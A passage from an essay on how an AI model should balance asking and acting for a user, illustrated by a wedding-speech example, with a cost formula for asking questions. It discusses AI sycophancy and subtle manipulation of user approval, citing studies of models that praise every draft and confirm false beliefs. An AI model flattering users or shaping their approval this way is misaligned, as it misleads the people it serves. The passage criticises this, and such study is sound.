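A useful test is whether the assistant could tell Leah what it was doing without defeating the purpose. "I can write this, or ask you some questions and shape your answers into a speech" passes. Writing a dull draft so that she will have to improve it fails, even if she ends up with a speech she is proud of. Adding a polite phrase such as "but you know best" isn't enough to pass, because it gives her no choice that she didn't already have. Sharma and colleagues found that the model they used to grade responses sometimes treated identical advice differently when only one version included such a phrase.

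The obvious alternative to guessing is asking, which has a cost, since people who just want a speech will find the questions annoying. Let *p* be the proportion of people making a certain request who would be sorry to get the finished product, *q* the chance that a question would bring this out, *L* the loss to each of them if it doesn't, and *c* the annoyance to everyone who has to answer. Asking is worthwhile when:

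*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one in ten people who ask for a wedding speech would regret it, that a question would reveal this half the time, and that the loss is 50 times as bad as the annoyance of being asked. The expected benefit of asking is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5, against 1 for the annoyance, so the assistant should ask. If only one in a thousand people would regret having a machine rename their recordings, as Sam's did, the expected benefit is 0.025, and the assistant should rename them without asking. For the speech, the question adds almost no annoyance anyway, because the assistant already has to ask about Dana.

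Asking Leah doesn't remove the need for a theory of well-being, because the five rules disagree about the size of *L*. But a rough estimate is enough, since the assistant should still ask her even if the loss were half as large.

### When the assistant produces the approval

The assistant may also have influenced Leah's answer. When she says she is no good at this kind of thing, it replies that nearly everyone gets help with speeches and that its draft sounds exactly like her. Reassured, she reads the draft out on Saturday, and a year later she is still pleased with it. This lasting approval seems to be what the designer was aiming at, but it rests on praise she might have discounted if she had known the assistant would say the same to anyone.

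Edelman and colleagues say that when a user is satisfied, there may be no clear way to tell whether a system has learned her preferences or subtly manipulated her. They add that in a long conversation it becomes hard to separate the preferences she would report unprompted from suggestions she has simply accepted. Waiting for her later approval doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant's influence can outlast the conversation. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some people kept believing what Claude had confirmed for them.

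Dworkin's conditions on genuine endorsement, which exclude fear and hidden alternatives, help with some of this. An assistant doesn't frighten Leah, but it can easily narrow her options. If it only ever offers finished text, she may come to think that she can't write, and approve of the arrangement for that reason. Offering her a finished draft, an outline to fill in and an interview would keep her other options in view, although most tired people will probably choose whatever it lists first.

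Flattery needs a different test, such as Sher's idea that endorsement counts if it responds to reasons. If Leah would reconsider her approval after learning that the assistant praised every draft, she has good judgement but was missing a fact she needed, and the remedy is for the assistant to stop doing so. If nothing could change her mind, her approval is weak evidence that the speech was good for her.

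These tests can't require approval that nobody has influenced. Leah's views about wedding speeches come from films, from her mother and from the last wedding she went to. An assistant that answers honestly when she asks whether the second joke is funny will influence her too, and she has reason to want that influence.

### Nine words about a life

Leah's nine-word request doesn't mention that she and Dana didn't speak for four years, or that Leah has a stammer and wants short sentences. A friend in Nina's position would know these things, but the assistant may have to judge what is good for Leah from a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues had the same limitation in their research, and say that some of what they wanted to know, such as whether people acted on advice, depends on context from other conversations. The METUX distinction between a single task and a whole life also applies,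 because a series of good speeches and kind messages could gradually leave Leah less sure of her own voice without this being visible in any single conversation.

The assistant could remember more about Leah. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a system that knew a person's values would be less likely to distort them. But OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened in general. Training determines whether a system that knows Leah well uses that knowledge to help her or to please her.

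She could instead tell the assistant in advance how she wants it to behave. When she has time to reflect, she might write, "When I'm going to say something to my family, ask me questions before you draft anything. For everything else, just do it." This instruction expresses considered approval that she has actually given, so the assistant has less need to guess at it. She also knows how she wants to be helped better than a designer could, and she can give the instruction without telling the assistant her life story.

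If she then writes at midnight, "Skip the questions, I just want a speech", her request conflicts with her earlier instruction. Margo's carer faced a similar conflict, but Leah can still reconsider her instruction, while Margo could no longer reconsider what she had signed. The assistant should remind Leah once of what she asked for and, if she still wants the speech, write it. Her earlier instruction justifies the reminder, but it is a poor reason to refuse her.

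Most people will never write such an instruction, so the designer still has to choose what the assistant does by default. OpenAI made a related point after its sycophantic update, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". But a default can differ between kinds of request. It seems reasonable for the assistant to rename files without asking, but to ask before writing something that a person will say in her own name to someone she loves.

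In the remaining case, Leah has a free week, understands her options and doesn't care who writes the speech. Hooker, or Wall and Sobel, might be right that spending an evening writing it would still do her some good. The assistant can mention that people sometimes enjoy it, much as Sládeček's government can cut the price of opera tickets. If she isn't interested, the assistant should write the best speech it can, because the choice to delegate is hers. A designer can accept this without deciding whether the evening would have been good for her.
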